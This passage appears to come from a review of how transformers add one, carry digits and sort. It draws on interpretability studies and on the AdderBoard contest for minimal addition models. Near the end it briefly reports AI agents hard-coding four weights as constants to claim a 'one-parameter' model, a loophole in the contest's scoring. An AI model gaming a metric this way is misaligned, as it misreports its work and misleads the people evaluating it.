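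This separates the two cases that a one-layer model without positions can't tell apart. With [3, 3, 3, 5] and one 3 written, the average is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5, so the model writes another 3. With [3, 3, 5] and two 3s written, the average is (2 − 2)/4, or 0, so the model writes 5.

The proof allows ε to be as large as ½, which is too large because the proof treats the head's output as the sum of the marks instead of their average. With three copies in the input and two already written, the average is only 1/5, so an ε of ½ would make the model move on too soon. For up to n copies, ε must be below 1/(2n − 1). This correction does not affect the basic design.

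The design also multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the list's length, which keeps attention concentrated as the list gets longer. Awasthi and Gupta tried this in trained models, with a learned constant in each layer:

| Training | Attention | Accuracy at length 50 | Accuracy at length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting only | standard | 89% | 0% |
| Sorting only | scaled with length | 99.4% | 45.2% |
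| With the auxiliary task | standard | 99.2% | 52.4% |
| With the auxiliary task | scaled with length | 99.7% | 64.8% |

This change sharpened attention without adding longer lists to the training data, so much of the failure on longer lists came from attention that was too diffuse.

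## How do trained models add one and carry?

At least two studies trained transformers to add one, both with binary numbers. *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) tested whether trained models follow a designed program. *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2023) worked out the method that its trained models used. The evidence on decimal carries comes from models that add two numbers.

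### Testing a designed program

The program that Lu and colleagues tested computes each bit of the answer by fetching the old bit, finding the carry, and outputting the XOR of the two. The carry is 1 exactly when all the lower bits are 1, just as a carry in decimal requires all the lower digits to be 9.

Lu and colleagues trained models with two layers, each with two heads and an MLP. The models read a number with its highest bit first, then a separator, and write the answer with its highest bit first. For 8, 12 and 16 bits, Lu and colleagues trained them on half of all possible numbers and tested them on the other half. For 20 and 24 bits, they split a random sample of 50,000 numbers in half. Test accuracy was 1.00 at every width. The 16-bit models had memorised their training data by about step 1,800 but did not generalise until about step 18,600.

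To look for the three steps inside a model, the researchers ran it on two inputs and copied one direction of the residual stream from the second run into the first. If that direction holds the carry, the output should change as if only the carry had changed. An optimiser searched for the best direction, and the score is the share of swaps with the predicted effect. Chance is 0.5. These are the scores for 16 bits:

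| Place in the model | Old bit | Carry | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the first attention | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| after the first MLP | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| after the second attention | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| after the second MLP | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The best scores for the three steps appear in the program's order, and the steps also emerged in that order during training. Two controls support the match between the model and the program. When Lu and colleagues replaced XOR with AND or OR in the program, the score for the new bit fell to about chance. In a model trained to subtract one, the old bit still scored 0.97, but the carry scored only 0.54.

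The hand-built incrementer produces the carry earlier than the trained models do. Its carry head outputs the carry as a single number, so a swap right after the attention would score close to 1, compared with 0.53 in the trained models. That low score is also evidence against the trained heads outputting only the average of the lower bits, because swapping the average would swap the carry too. The trained heads probably output information about the lower bits along several directions, which the MLP combines.

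The carry's score of 0.92 in the last row is hard to explain. After the second MLP, only a linear projection to the logits remains. If two inputs have the same new bit but different old bits and different carries, swapping the carry should flip the output of both. But swapping one direction moves their logits by equal amounts in opposite directions, so at most one of the two can flip. Half of all swaps are of this kind, so the score should be at most about 0.75. The main result depends on the score of 0.96 after the first MLP, where this limit doesn't apply.

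One-layer models matched the program poorly, and their weakest step scored 0.61. Lu and colleagues expected this because their program computes the carry in one MLP and the XOR in the next. But one layer is enough for the task if an attention head finds the carry, as in the hand-built design, so a one-layer model could add one by a different method.

The tests also provide little evidence about very long carries. A random 24-bit number has a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending in 16 or more ones, so the 25,000 test numbers probably include none. At any width, only two numbers produce a carry into the highest bit, so every swap of that carry must use one of them.

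### A shortcut that fails on all ones

Zhang and colleagues used models with a two-layer encoder, which reads the whole input, and a two-layer decoder, which writes the answer one token at a time. They trained the models on the numbers from 1 up to 131,072.

When the highest bit comes first, the model finds the last 0 in the input, copies everything before it, writes a 1, and fills the rest with 0s. It doesn't seem to work out a carry for each bit. For example, it turns 10011 into 10, then 1, then 00, or 10100. This is equivalent to the rule about lower bits, because the carry reaches the last 0 and every bit after it, but no bit before it.

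Interventions by Zhang and colleagues support this account. The model could still complete the rest of the answer after they corrupted bits it had already written. But when they changed the position signal of the bit before the final run of 1s, the model began writing a 1 followed by 0s at the next step. It therefore relies mainly on where the run starts.

The shortcut fails when the number contains no 0. For 111, the answer is 1000, which is one bit longer than the input. The models that write the highest bit first got every such number wrong. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues analysed most closely, 91% of all errors were answers with one 0 too few, such as 100 for 111. Only 17 of the numbers up to 131,072 consist entirely of ones. The models of Lu and colleagues never have to produce a longer answer, because their task drops the overflow and turns 111 into 000.

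Models that write the lowest bit first learned a different method. They write 0s until they reach the first 0 in the input, write a 1 there, and copy the remaining bits. They decide whether to copy by checking whether they have already written a 1. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing one of the model's initial 0s to a 1. In about 93% of cases, the model then copied the rest of the input correctly.

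This check would also work for decimal numbers, because each 9 that receives the carry becomes 0 and the first digit other than 9 becomes at least 1.

When Zhang and colleagues limited training to carries of at most three places, the highest-first models got worse at longer carries, especially with a low learning rate, while the lowest-first models changed little. This is probably because the lowest-first models need only the previous carry at each step, as *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) argues for addition.

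### Adding one without a carry

*From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* describes a model trained to reverse a list of eight tokens and add one to each, modulo 4. The model has one head, 16 neurons and a four-dimensional residual stream, and it got every held-out list right. The post concludes that the head fetches each token and the MLP adds one.

The post supports this with two ablations. Accuracy fell to 29.19% when the attention output was set to zero and to 17.67% when the MLP output was. The loss of the MLP therefore did more damage, although the post describes the loss of attention as more severe. Guessing one of four tokens would give 25%, so the ablations show that the model needs both parts, but they don't show what each part does.

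The choice of held-out lists affects these figures too. According to the post, the lists are shuffled before the split, but the printed code doesn't shuffle them. The first held-out list, 3 2 2 2 1 2 0 0, is the one that would come first in that set without shuffling. Every held-out list therefore starts with 3, followed by 2 or 3, and a model that ignored its input could score above 25%.

The predictions before and after the MLP, which the post gives for four output positions of one list, are more informative. At the first position, the correct answer already has a probability of 99.6% before the MLP, so the OV circuit and the unembedding can do at least some of the addition. At the other three, the most likely answer before the MLP is 0, which is correct only at the fourth position. The MLP changes the second and third answers to the correct 2 and 3.

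In the attention pattern printed in the post, the fifth output position gives all eight input tokens together only about 0.2% of its attention, so the head does not always simply fetch the right token. A one-layer model has no other source of information about the input, so the token must affect the answer either through this tiny weight or by changing how much attention is left for other positions. The second would resemble the attention-only incrementer, in which the digit influences where the heads attend.

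### Successor heads

Language models learn to find the next item in a sequence without being trained specifically for it. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould and colleagues describe attention heads that map an item to the one after it, such as January to February or 3 to 4. They found these heads in models whose sizes differ by a factor of almost 1,000. A typical successor head attends to the latest item, and its OV circuit raises the logit of the next one. The shifted copying table in the attention-only incrementer performs the same operation.

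Gould and colleagues also broke down the heads' inputs into simpler features and found ten that correspond to remainders modulo 10. The feature for 2 is present in the tokens 2, 32 and 172, and in "February", "second" and "twelve". Replacing this feature with the one for 3 would give the last digit of the next number, but the model also needs other information to distinguish 33 from 173 and to change the tens digit when adding one to 39. If 39 is a single token, the model can look up the whole answer without carrying.

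*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) measured how well individual attention heads produce successors. Head 9.1 scored 87% on numerals from 1 to 97 and 91% on number words, while the average head scored about 3% on each. Head 9.1 also scored 59% for copying numerals, so its output often favours the current number as well as the next one.

Successor heads typically attend to the current token, but not every candidate does. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters on sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. The models chose the right next item 76% to 81% of the time. In OLMo and OLMoE, the leading candidates gave at least 78% of their attention to the current token. In Pythia, the leading candidate gave 91% to the previous token and 7% to the current one. The search looked only at attention, so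 it may have missed a more typical successor head in Pythia, or Pythia may use a different mechanism.

Models can also learn to add an extra one to a sum from examples in the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies this with off-by-one addition and traces it to a group of attention heads that also help with addition in base 8.

### Numbers on circles

In the hand-built circular embedding, adding one is a rotation. Trained language models often have periodic number features too. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined Gemma 2 2B as it added three-digit numbers. The digits formed a visible circle in layer 25 but were not clearly separated in layer 15. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which slow waves represent a number's approximate size and fast waves help with modular arithmetic. It also cites work that found models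 place numbers on a helix and build the helix for a sum from the helices of the two numbers being added.

Periodic features don't appear in every trained model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained only on addition, how the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether they emerge. When each number is a single token, several strategies are possible, and the result also depends on the optimiser.

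A circle is therefore compatible with adding one by rotation, but it doesn't prove that the model does so. A circle of ten digits also doesn't handle carries, because it turns 9 into 0 without changing the next digit. An addition model that McDougall published as a puzzle in September 2023, a month before the sorting puzzle, combines a circle with a way to find carries. It places digit sums on the circle, and its attention follows a hierarchy over the digits, which could help it find the nearest lower pair of digits that determines whether there is a carry.

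### What addition shows about adding one

Adding one is the same as adding 00001. At the lowest place, only a 9 starts a carry. At every other place, the second digit is 0, so a carry continues only if the first digit is 9, making the pair sum to 9. A model that handles every run of pairs summing to 9 in addition can therefore also add one. But high accuracy on random sums isn't enough to show that a model handles these runs, because most carries in random sums don't pass through any pair that sums to 9.

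Two random digits sum to 10 or more with a probability of 45%, and to exactly 9 with a probability of 10%. The chance that a carry reaches a given place after passing through k pairs that sum to 9 is therefore 0.45 × 10⁻ᵏ. For three such pairs, this is about one sum in 2,200. When adding one, the equivalent carry occurs in only one number in 10,000, because the units digit must also be a 9. Errors on long chains add little to the average loss, so training does little to correct them.

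### The failure on chains of nines

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with three heads and an MLP to add five-digit numbers. It writes the highest digit first. For a digit in the middle of the answer, each head reads a different pair of digits:

- One head reads the pair at the digit's own place and supplies the sum without a carry.
- Another reads the pair one place below, which may produce a carry, sum to exactly 9, or do neither.
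- The remaining head reads the pair two places below and reports whether it produces a carry.

The MLP then combines these results. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 cases, and Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP has memorised the answer to each one, although they didn't test this directly. They tested the heads by replacing each one's output with its average. On sums without carries, this raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7 for the head for the digit's own place, but only to 0.08 for either of the other heads.

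This method looks only two places down. Quirke and Barez wrote it out as pseudocode, which gives these results for 1999 + 1:

| Place | Sum of the pair | Correct carry in | Carry in by the pseudocode | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| units | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tens | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hundreds | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| thousands | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For 1999 + 1, the pseudocode gives 1000 instead of 2000. At the thousands place, the hundreds digits sum to 9, so it checks whether the tens digits produce a carry. The tens digits also sum to only 9, and the pseudocode doesn't check whether the units carry into them, so it misses the carry. When adding one, it therefore fails exactly when a number ends in 999, and gets 99.9% of random numbers right.

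The trained model shows the same weakness. Quirke and Barez predicted it from their analysis and then found low loss on sums like 45 + 55 but high loss on sums like 445 + 555. A second model, with a different random seed, optimiser and answer format, had the same problem. The pseudocode may describe the highest answer digits less well, because the model uses more of its attention there in a way Quirke and Barez did not work out.

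### What the later models fixed

A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because Quirke and Barez had already made chains of 9s more common in the training data. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that adding still more of these chains made one-layer models learn faster but did not lower their final loss. Using four or five heads did not help either. The smallest model that did much better had two layers with three heads each.

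A second layer helps in adding two numbers because the two digits of a pair are at different positions, and no position contains the information that they sum to 9 until attention has brought them together. When adding one, a single digit is enough to determine whether it would pass on an incoming carry, so the hand-built carry head needs only one layer. The failure of one-layer adders therefore doesn't mean that a one-layer model trained to add one would also fail.

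Quirke and colleagues use three carry states to describe the larger models' method. A pair of digits is in state 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U (uncertain) if it sums to 9. To find the carry into a place, the method starts with the pair just below and replaces each U with the state of the next pair down. The units pair is never uncertain, so the result is always 0 or 1.

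When adding one, only the units place can be in state 1. Every other place is in state U if its digit is 9 and in state 0 otherwise. In 1999, the hundreds, tens and units are in states U, U and 1, so there is a carry into the thousands. In 1989, they are in states U, 0 and 1, and the 0 in the tens means there is no carry into the thousands, whatever the units digit is. The method therefore carries into a place exactly when all the lower digits are 9.

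For these models, 60% of the training examples were altered to include more hard cases. Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. They can solve sums such as 5555555555 + 4444444448, in which the carry passes through nine pairs.

Quirke and colleagues found the parts that this method requires in all 27 models that add accurately, and studied four models in more detail. When they swapped only the information that determines a carry, only the expected digit changed. In one five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages, and the model retained 94% of its accuracy. When they kept a random set of 48 components instead, it retained none.

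The evidence is weaker for how the trained model resolves a chain of carries. Several heads deliver each carry, and no single head is necessary. The hand-built carry head picks out the digit that decides the carry by attending to a lower digit other than 9. Quirke and colleagues did not establish that any one head in the trained model picks out that digit.

### Which layer does what

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) describes a similar division of work in two-layer models with bidirectional attention, which add three-digit numbers whose sum is below 1,000. The first layer brings each pair of digits together, and its output separates sums below 10 from larger ones, with 9 as a special case. In the second layer, attention determines where a carry is needed, and the MLP adds it.

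Kruthoff tested this by setting parts of the second layer to zero in six trained models. Without the MLP, about 90% or more of the digits were correct at places that needed no carry. At places that needed a carry, 86% to 100% of the digits were exactly one too low.

Removing the more important of the two heads had the opposite effect. The models still added every carry they should have, but at places that could receive a carry and didn't need one, they were right only 31% to 58% of the time. Otherwise, the digit was one too high. This suggests that the head mainly prevents unnecessary carries. The hand-built carry head also adds a carry unless it finds a lower digit that blocks it. But the results varied widely between the six models, and the zeros themselves may have caused some of the errors.

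The MLP does more in these models than in the hand-built incrementer, where the attention head adds the carry to the digit and one neuron turns a 10 into a 0. Three-digit sums can't test long carry chains, because a carry that starts at the units can pass through only one 9.

### Carries in large language models

Small models trained only on arithmetic may not be a good guide to general language models. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that they are, and they cite an analysis in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining lookup tables with estimates of magnitude.

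Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers in *The Shape of Addition*. They propose that the model represents the total from the lower places as a continuous quantity, measured in units of the current place, and rounds it down to get the carry. If the quantity is 1.51, the carry is 1. This would explain why some carries are difficult, since small errors in the estimate matter only when it is close to a whole number. Mistakes there make the digit one too high or too low. Activations in the final layer fit this proposal. They vary smoothly with the quantity, and those for wrong answers lie mostly between the clusters for neighbouring digits.

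When adding one, this method would be least reliable on runs of 9s. At the thousands place, 1999 + 1 gives a quantity of 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1, while 1998 + 1 gives 0.999. Only a thousandth separates a carry from no carry, and each additional 9 shrinks that difference tenfold. A small error could make the model write 1000 for 1999 + 1 or 2999 for 1998 + 1. Wen and colleagues did not test this case, and a language model may have other ways to handle such familiar numbers.

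The hand-built carry head doesn't have this problem, because a lower digit other than 9 blocks the carry equally well from any distance.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined sums with 15 of what it calls close carries and found that, in some language models, errors at these carries are roughly independent of each other. This fits a model that estimates each carry separately better than one that passes carries along from digit to digit, where one mistake could cause others further up. Several of the models were also less likely to make a mistake at the last close carry, which has the fewest digits below it.

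## How far apart are the models people can build and the models training finds?

Early in 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer they could to add two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code's model had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. The experiment grew into AdderBoard, a public contest on the same task that ranks trained and hand-coded weights separately. There is no such contest for adding one, but an AdderBoard model that can add any two ten-digit numbers can also add one, written as 0000000001.

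### The rules and the records

To qualify, a model must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The checking script also includes ten edge cases, such as the longest possible carries. The model must have at least one self-attention layer and output its answer one digit at a time. The code that runs the model must be generic, so that code can't pair up digits or store a carry between steps. Models in the trained class can be trained with any general-purpose algorithm, including evolutionary search.

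The score is the number of distinct parameters. A weight shared by several parts of the model counts once. Learned position encodings count in full, while fixed ones are not counted.

A model can reach the 99% threshold without a method that works for every sum. It could miss every carry that has passed through three or more pairs of digits summing to 9 and still qualify easily, because it would get only about 0.3% of random sums wrong. Most of the leading entries score 100%, though, which leaves much less room for such a gap.

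In late February 2026, the smallest hand-coded model had 36 parameters and the smallest trained one had 311. In March, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) described a trained model with 57 parameters. By April, the leaderboard records were 10 parameters for hand-coded models and 62 for trained ones, but the leaderboard still listed MicroAdder at an earlier size of 67.

In October, Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* on a hand-coded model with 5 parameters. An AI agent designed it from the rules in eight minutes for $1.05. The model passed the contest's checking script with three different sets of random sums, and Ganesan submitted it to the leaderboard.

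Several early entrants saw accuracy collapse when their models had fewer than about 800 parameters. Later record-setting models were trained successfully below that size, which shows that the limit came from the earlier designs and training methods, not from the task.

### A hand-coded model that never computes a carry

Litzenberger built the 36-parameter model that led the hand-coded class in February. According to the blog post *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, the model tracks how much of the sum it still has to write and uses that remainder to choose each digit.

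The inputs have ten digits each, highest first, with zeros in front if necessary, and the answer has eleven. The model has two layers:

1. A head in the first layer gives each position a power of ten. It uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. With a slope of ln 10, the attention to a marker falls tenfold with each step away from it. The start token, the plus sign and the equals sign are the markers, so the powers of ten restart for each number.
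2. The first MLP multiplies each digit by its power of ten. It can do this because it is gated, which means that it multiplies two functions of its input. Digits after the equals sign count as negative.
3. The head in the second layer attends equally to every position. Its output is the sum of the two inputs, minus what the model has already written, divided by the number of positions.
4. For each possible next digit v, the second MLP measures how far the remainder is from v + ½ in units of the current place. It divides v + ½ by the number of positions too, so that the two are comparable. The closest digit gets the highest logit.

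For 47 + 85, the total is 132. At the hundreds place, the remainder is 1.32 hundreds, which is closest to 1.5, so the model writes 1. This leaves 3.2 tens, which is closest to 3.5, so it writes 3. Exactly 2 units are left, which is equally close to 1.5 and 2.5, so the model has to round up.

Litzenberger mentions this tie only for the last digit, but it occurs at any place where the rest of the answer is zeros. Adding one to a run of 9s always produces such a tie, so the design depends on the same small differences as the continuous estimate that Wen and colleagues propose for Qwen3-4B. For eleven-digit answers, the design needs at least 11 significant digits of precision. Litzenberger uses 64-bit floating-point numbers because 32-bit ones have only about 7.

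The first step also needs a change to the softmax. Normal attention weights add up to one, so a head with only one marker to attend to would give it full attention at any distance. Litzenberger adds 1 to the softmax's denominator and lowers the scores by 30. The added 1 then dominates the denominator, so the attention falls almost exactly tenfold with each step of distance.

Litzenberger doubts that training could find this solution. The very large logits would probably make training unstable, and hardly anyone trains in 64-bit precision.

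### A smaller design that reads the carry from its own answer

The 5-parameter model in Ganesan writes the lowest digit first and uses carries. Let s be the sum of the previous pair of digits, and o the digit the model wrote for that pair. If the pair produced a carry, s − o is 10, or 9 if a carry also came in. If it didn't, s − o is 0, or −1 if a carry came in.

One head supplies a third of this difference, and a steep sigmoid function turns it into a carry of 1 or 0. The other head supplies the sum of the current pair. The possible outputs lie on a circle, so a sum of 12 lands on 2 without a separate step to wrap around.

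For 1999 + 1, the differences are 10 − 0 at the units and 9 − 0 at the tens and hundreds, so all three places carry, and the last 9 is no harder to process than the first.

### A trained model with 57 parameters

Zarechnev's 57-parameter model, trained from random weights, gets all 10,010 test sums right. It has one layer, with one attention head and two MLP neurons, and writes the lowest digit first.

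The model's residual stream has five dimensions, two for the digit and three for the position. The units digits of both inputs and of the answer share one position vector, the tens digits share another, and so on. The ten digits lie along an arc of a circle, and three learned numbers (the radius, the starting angle and the step) determine all ten embeddings.

The head's attention scores depend only on token positions. Queries and keys share one matrix, which saves parameters but would make the score from position i to position j equal to the score from j to i. Rotating the queries by a learned angle removes this symmetry and adds one parameter.

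The interactive explainer *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* shows how an earlier version adds. To write a digit, the head divides its attention about equally between the two digits it must add. The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, so this direction gives the sum of the digits. The two neurons then detect whether there is a carry.

Zarechnev cut the model from 67 parameters to 57 by using one matrix to produce the head's values, serve as the MLP's second layer and help compute the logits. The model trained after this change used a different method to carry, which Zarechnev describes as passing the carry along through the digits already written. Those digits are available when the lowest digit comes first, and the 5-parameter model uses them in this way. This contradicts Zarechnev's claim, elsewhere in the same write-up, that a one-layer model can't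 do so because the earlier outputs don't exist yet.

### The curriculum

Long carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev added examples with many carries. At first, these made up 30% of the training data, and the program removed them once more than 90% of output tokens were correct. Accuracy then fell, the program restored the examples until accuracy rose, and the cycle repeated. Only about one in ten random seeds led to a working model.

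In the new schedule, 80% of the early examples have many carries, and this share falls steadily to zero regardless of accuracy. All three seeds Zarechnev tried with it worked. But three runs is a small sample, and the schedule and the share of hard examples changed together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. The comparison also involves models with 75 and 74 parameters. For the 57-parameter model, Zarechnev lists only one working seed.

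According to Zarechnev's code repository (published as evindor), the share of hard examples for the latest models falls from 80% to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. The 57-parameter model began to get whole sums right at around step 44,000, so fewer than 3% of the examples were hard by the time it could use what it had learned from them. The whole run takes 60,000 steps and about five minutes on one GPU.

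The architecture is also the result of a long search. Zarechnev started with another entrant's 242-parameter design, looked for redundancy in the trained weights, built that redundancy into the architecture as a constraint and retrained. For example, an earlier version could place the digits on an ellipse, but the two axes were within 0.5% of each other after training, so Zarechnev replaced the ellipse with a circle and saved a parameter. Some constraints worked only in smaller models. Sharing one set of normalisation weights failed with a six-dimensional residual stream but worked with a five-dimensional one.

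### What the parameter counts compare

Litzenberger's design shows how much a count depends on the rules and on small design choices:

| What counts, or what changes | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Every non-zero weight | 95 |
| Identity mappings are free | 36 |
| The design also reuses an embedding dimension | 28 |
| Some heads use rotary position encodings instead | about 22 |
| Embeddings are free as well | about 12 |

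The code file *TinyAdder* also has a 9-parameter version, which generates its weights from nine distinct numbers. Litzenberger admits that this version stretches the rules.

AdderBoard doesn't count fixed position encodings as parameters, which helps the trained models too. Zarechnev reduced the parameter count by four by fixing numbers that an earlier version had learned, such as the size of the circle on which the positions lie. The model still uses these numbers, but they no longer count. A separate contest on the same task also counts frozen parameters and most stored constants, according to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*.

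In a later session, Ganesan's agents used a more blatant loophole to reduce the 5-parameter model to "one parameter". They wrote the other four weights into the code as constants. The agents noted that a reviewer might object, and Ganesan's stricter parameter counter still gave 5.

None of these counts includes the precision of each parameter or the computation built into the architecture. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu suggests that a recurrent network could probably add with fewer than 10 parameters, because it can carry a state from one step to the next.

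Zarechnev uses the counts to measure how many extra parameters training requires. The smallest hand-coded models known at the time had 36 to 40 parameters, so a trained model with 57 had about 1.4 times as many as a 40-parameter one. But this ratio depends on the smallest hand-coded model found so far. Later hand-coded models with 10 and 5 parameters raise it to 5.7 and 11.4 for the same trained model.

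The trained figure also depends partly on human design. Zarechnev decided that matching digits should share a position and that digits should lie on an arc, so training did not have to find these arrangements. A 57-parameter model with less of the solution built into its architecture might not train at all.

The contest therefore shows that very small solutions exist and that training can find some of them. It provides little evidence about how likely training is to find a particular solution in an ordinary transformer.

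### Are short programs the ones that training finds?

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* offers a general answer for models that have to handle inputs longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to do so if three conditions hold:

- One set of transformer weights can solve the task at every length.
- A short program in RASP-L, their restricted version of RASP, describes the solution.
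- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer can represent but probably won't learn. Its variables are small whole numbers, and the only arithmetic it allows on positions is comparing them and moving to the next or previous one. This excludes RASP's counting sorter, which compares each item's rank with a position. RASP-L also adds an operation that takes the minimum or maximum of the selected values, which lets the next-larger method fit in one line.

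Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture by training standard causal transformers on tasks with and without short programs:

| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | yes | nearly perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Finding the most frequent item | yes | perfect at 10 or more tokens beyond the training length |
| Copying distinct items | yes | perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
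| Copying a string of two repeated symbols | no | failed |
| Addition in the usual format | no | no better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | no | no better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

Counting is the closest of these tasks to adding one. Given 2 and 5, the model writes 2, 3, 4, 5. Each number is a single token, so every step before the end adds one without a carry. The model also has to find the endpoint in the prompt and stop there. Models trained on only one length did not generalise at all.

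This result is less certain than it seems because only one of Huang and colleagues' ten counting models generalised. They tested at up to three times the training length rather than twice, which may explain part of the difference.

### How the format of addition changes the result

Zhou and colleagues then changed the format of addition so that a shorter program would solve it. They put the same letter before digits in the same place, so that 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7. The model can then find the digits it needs by looking for the letter, without calculating positions. If it also writes the lowest digit first, it gives the answer, 91, as b1a9 and can work out each carry from the previous output.

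With the letters, models generalised to longer random sums whether they wrote the lowest or the highest digit first. On sums with the longest possible carry, such as 381 + 619, most models that wrote the lowest digit first succeeded at length 50 once training included lengths above 40, but models that wrote the highest digit first failed. A RASP-L program also exists for writing the highest digit first, but it is much longer than the one for the lowest digit first.

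More varied data closed this gap. Zhou and colleagues chose the length of the carry chain uniformly at random, then picked a sum with a chain of that length. Models trained on these sums could handle the longest carries even when they wrote the highest digit first. MicroAdder's curriculum also made long carries common, although all its numbers have ten digits. Both results suggest that models often miss the general method for carrying because random data rarely require it.

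The conjecture has some weak points. Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L to contain what transformers learn easily, so the conjecture's success on familiar tasks is partly by design. A task counts as hard if nobody has written a short program for it, but someone might find one later. The changes to addition are stronger evidence, because the researchers used the conjecture to choose them. Since the conjecture concerns only what is likely, it doesn't explain why Gatmiry and colleagues got sorters that generalise with some random seeds but not with others.

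Zhou and colleagues present RASP-L as a way to predict which tasks models will learn. They don't claim that the trained weights resemble a compiled program, and they leave the mechanism to later work.

### Helping training find the program

The compiler in *ALTA*, which produced the adder that works through one pair of digits per step, can also produce transformer weights that solve parity at every length. But models trained only on inputs and answers did not match that solution on longer inputs. *ALTA* also trained models on the program's intermediate states, which give the optimiser much more information about the intended method. Whether a model learned the method still depended on choices such as the position encoding.

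In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) constrained the model's design but didn't show it a solution. Each head read named variables, and a simple rule determined where it attended. They could then convert the whole trained model into Python code that gave the same outputs. On short lists, their sorter was more than 99% accurate.

The program that training found consists largely of separate rules for particular tokens and positions, unlike the counting sorter written by Weiss and colleagues. In the main type of head that Friedman and colleagues use, each query value matches just one key value, so a single head can't select all smaller items. A person can follow any one of the rules, but it is harder to see why the rules together sort a list.

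Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, gave the attention heads and MLPs random weights, froze them, and trained only the embeddings and the output matrix. With a wide enough residual stream, these models could still add decimal numbers. Training could only find embeddings that used what the random layers already computed, rather than build a carry head or any other part inside them.

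Unlike AdderBoard's entries, which have few parameters and careful designs, these models are large and have layers that nobody designed for addition. A high score on addition is therefore weak evidence that training has shaped their attention heads or MLPs for the task.
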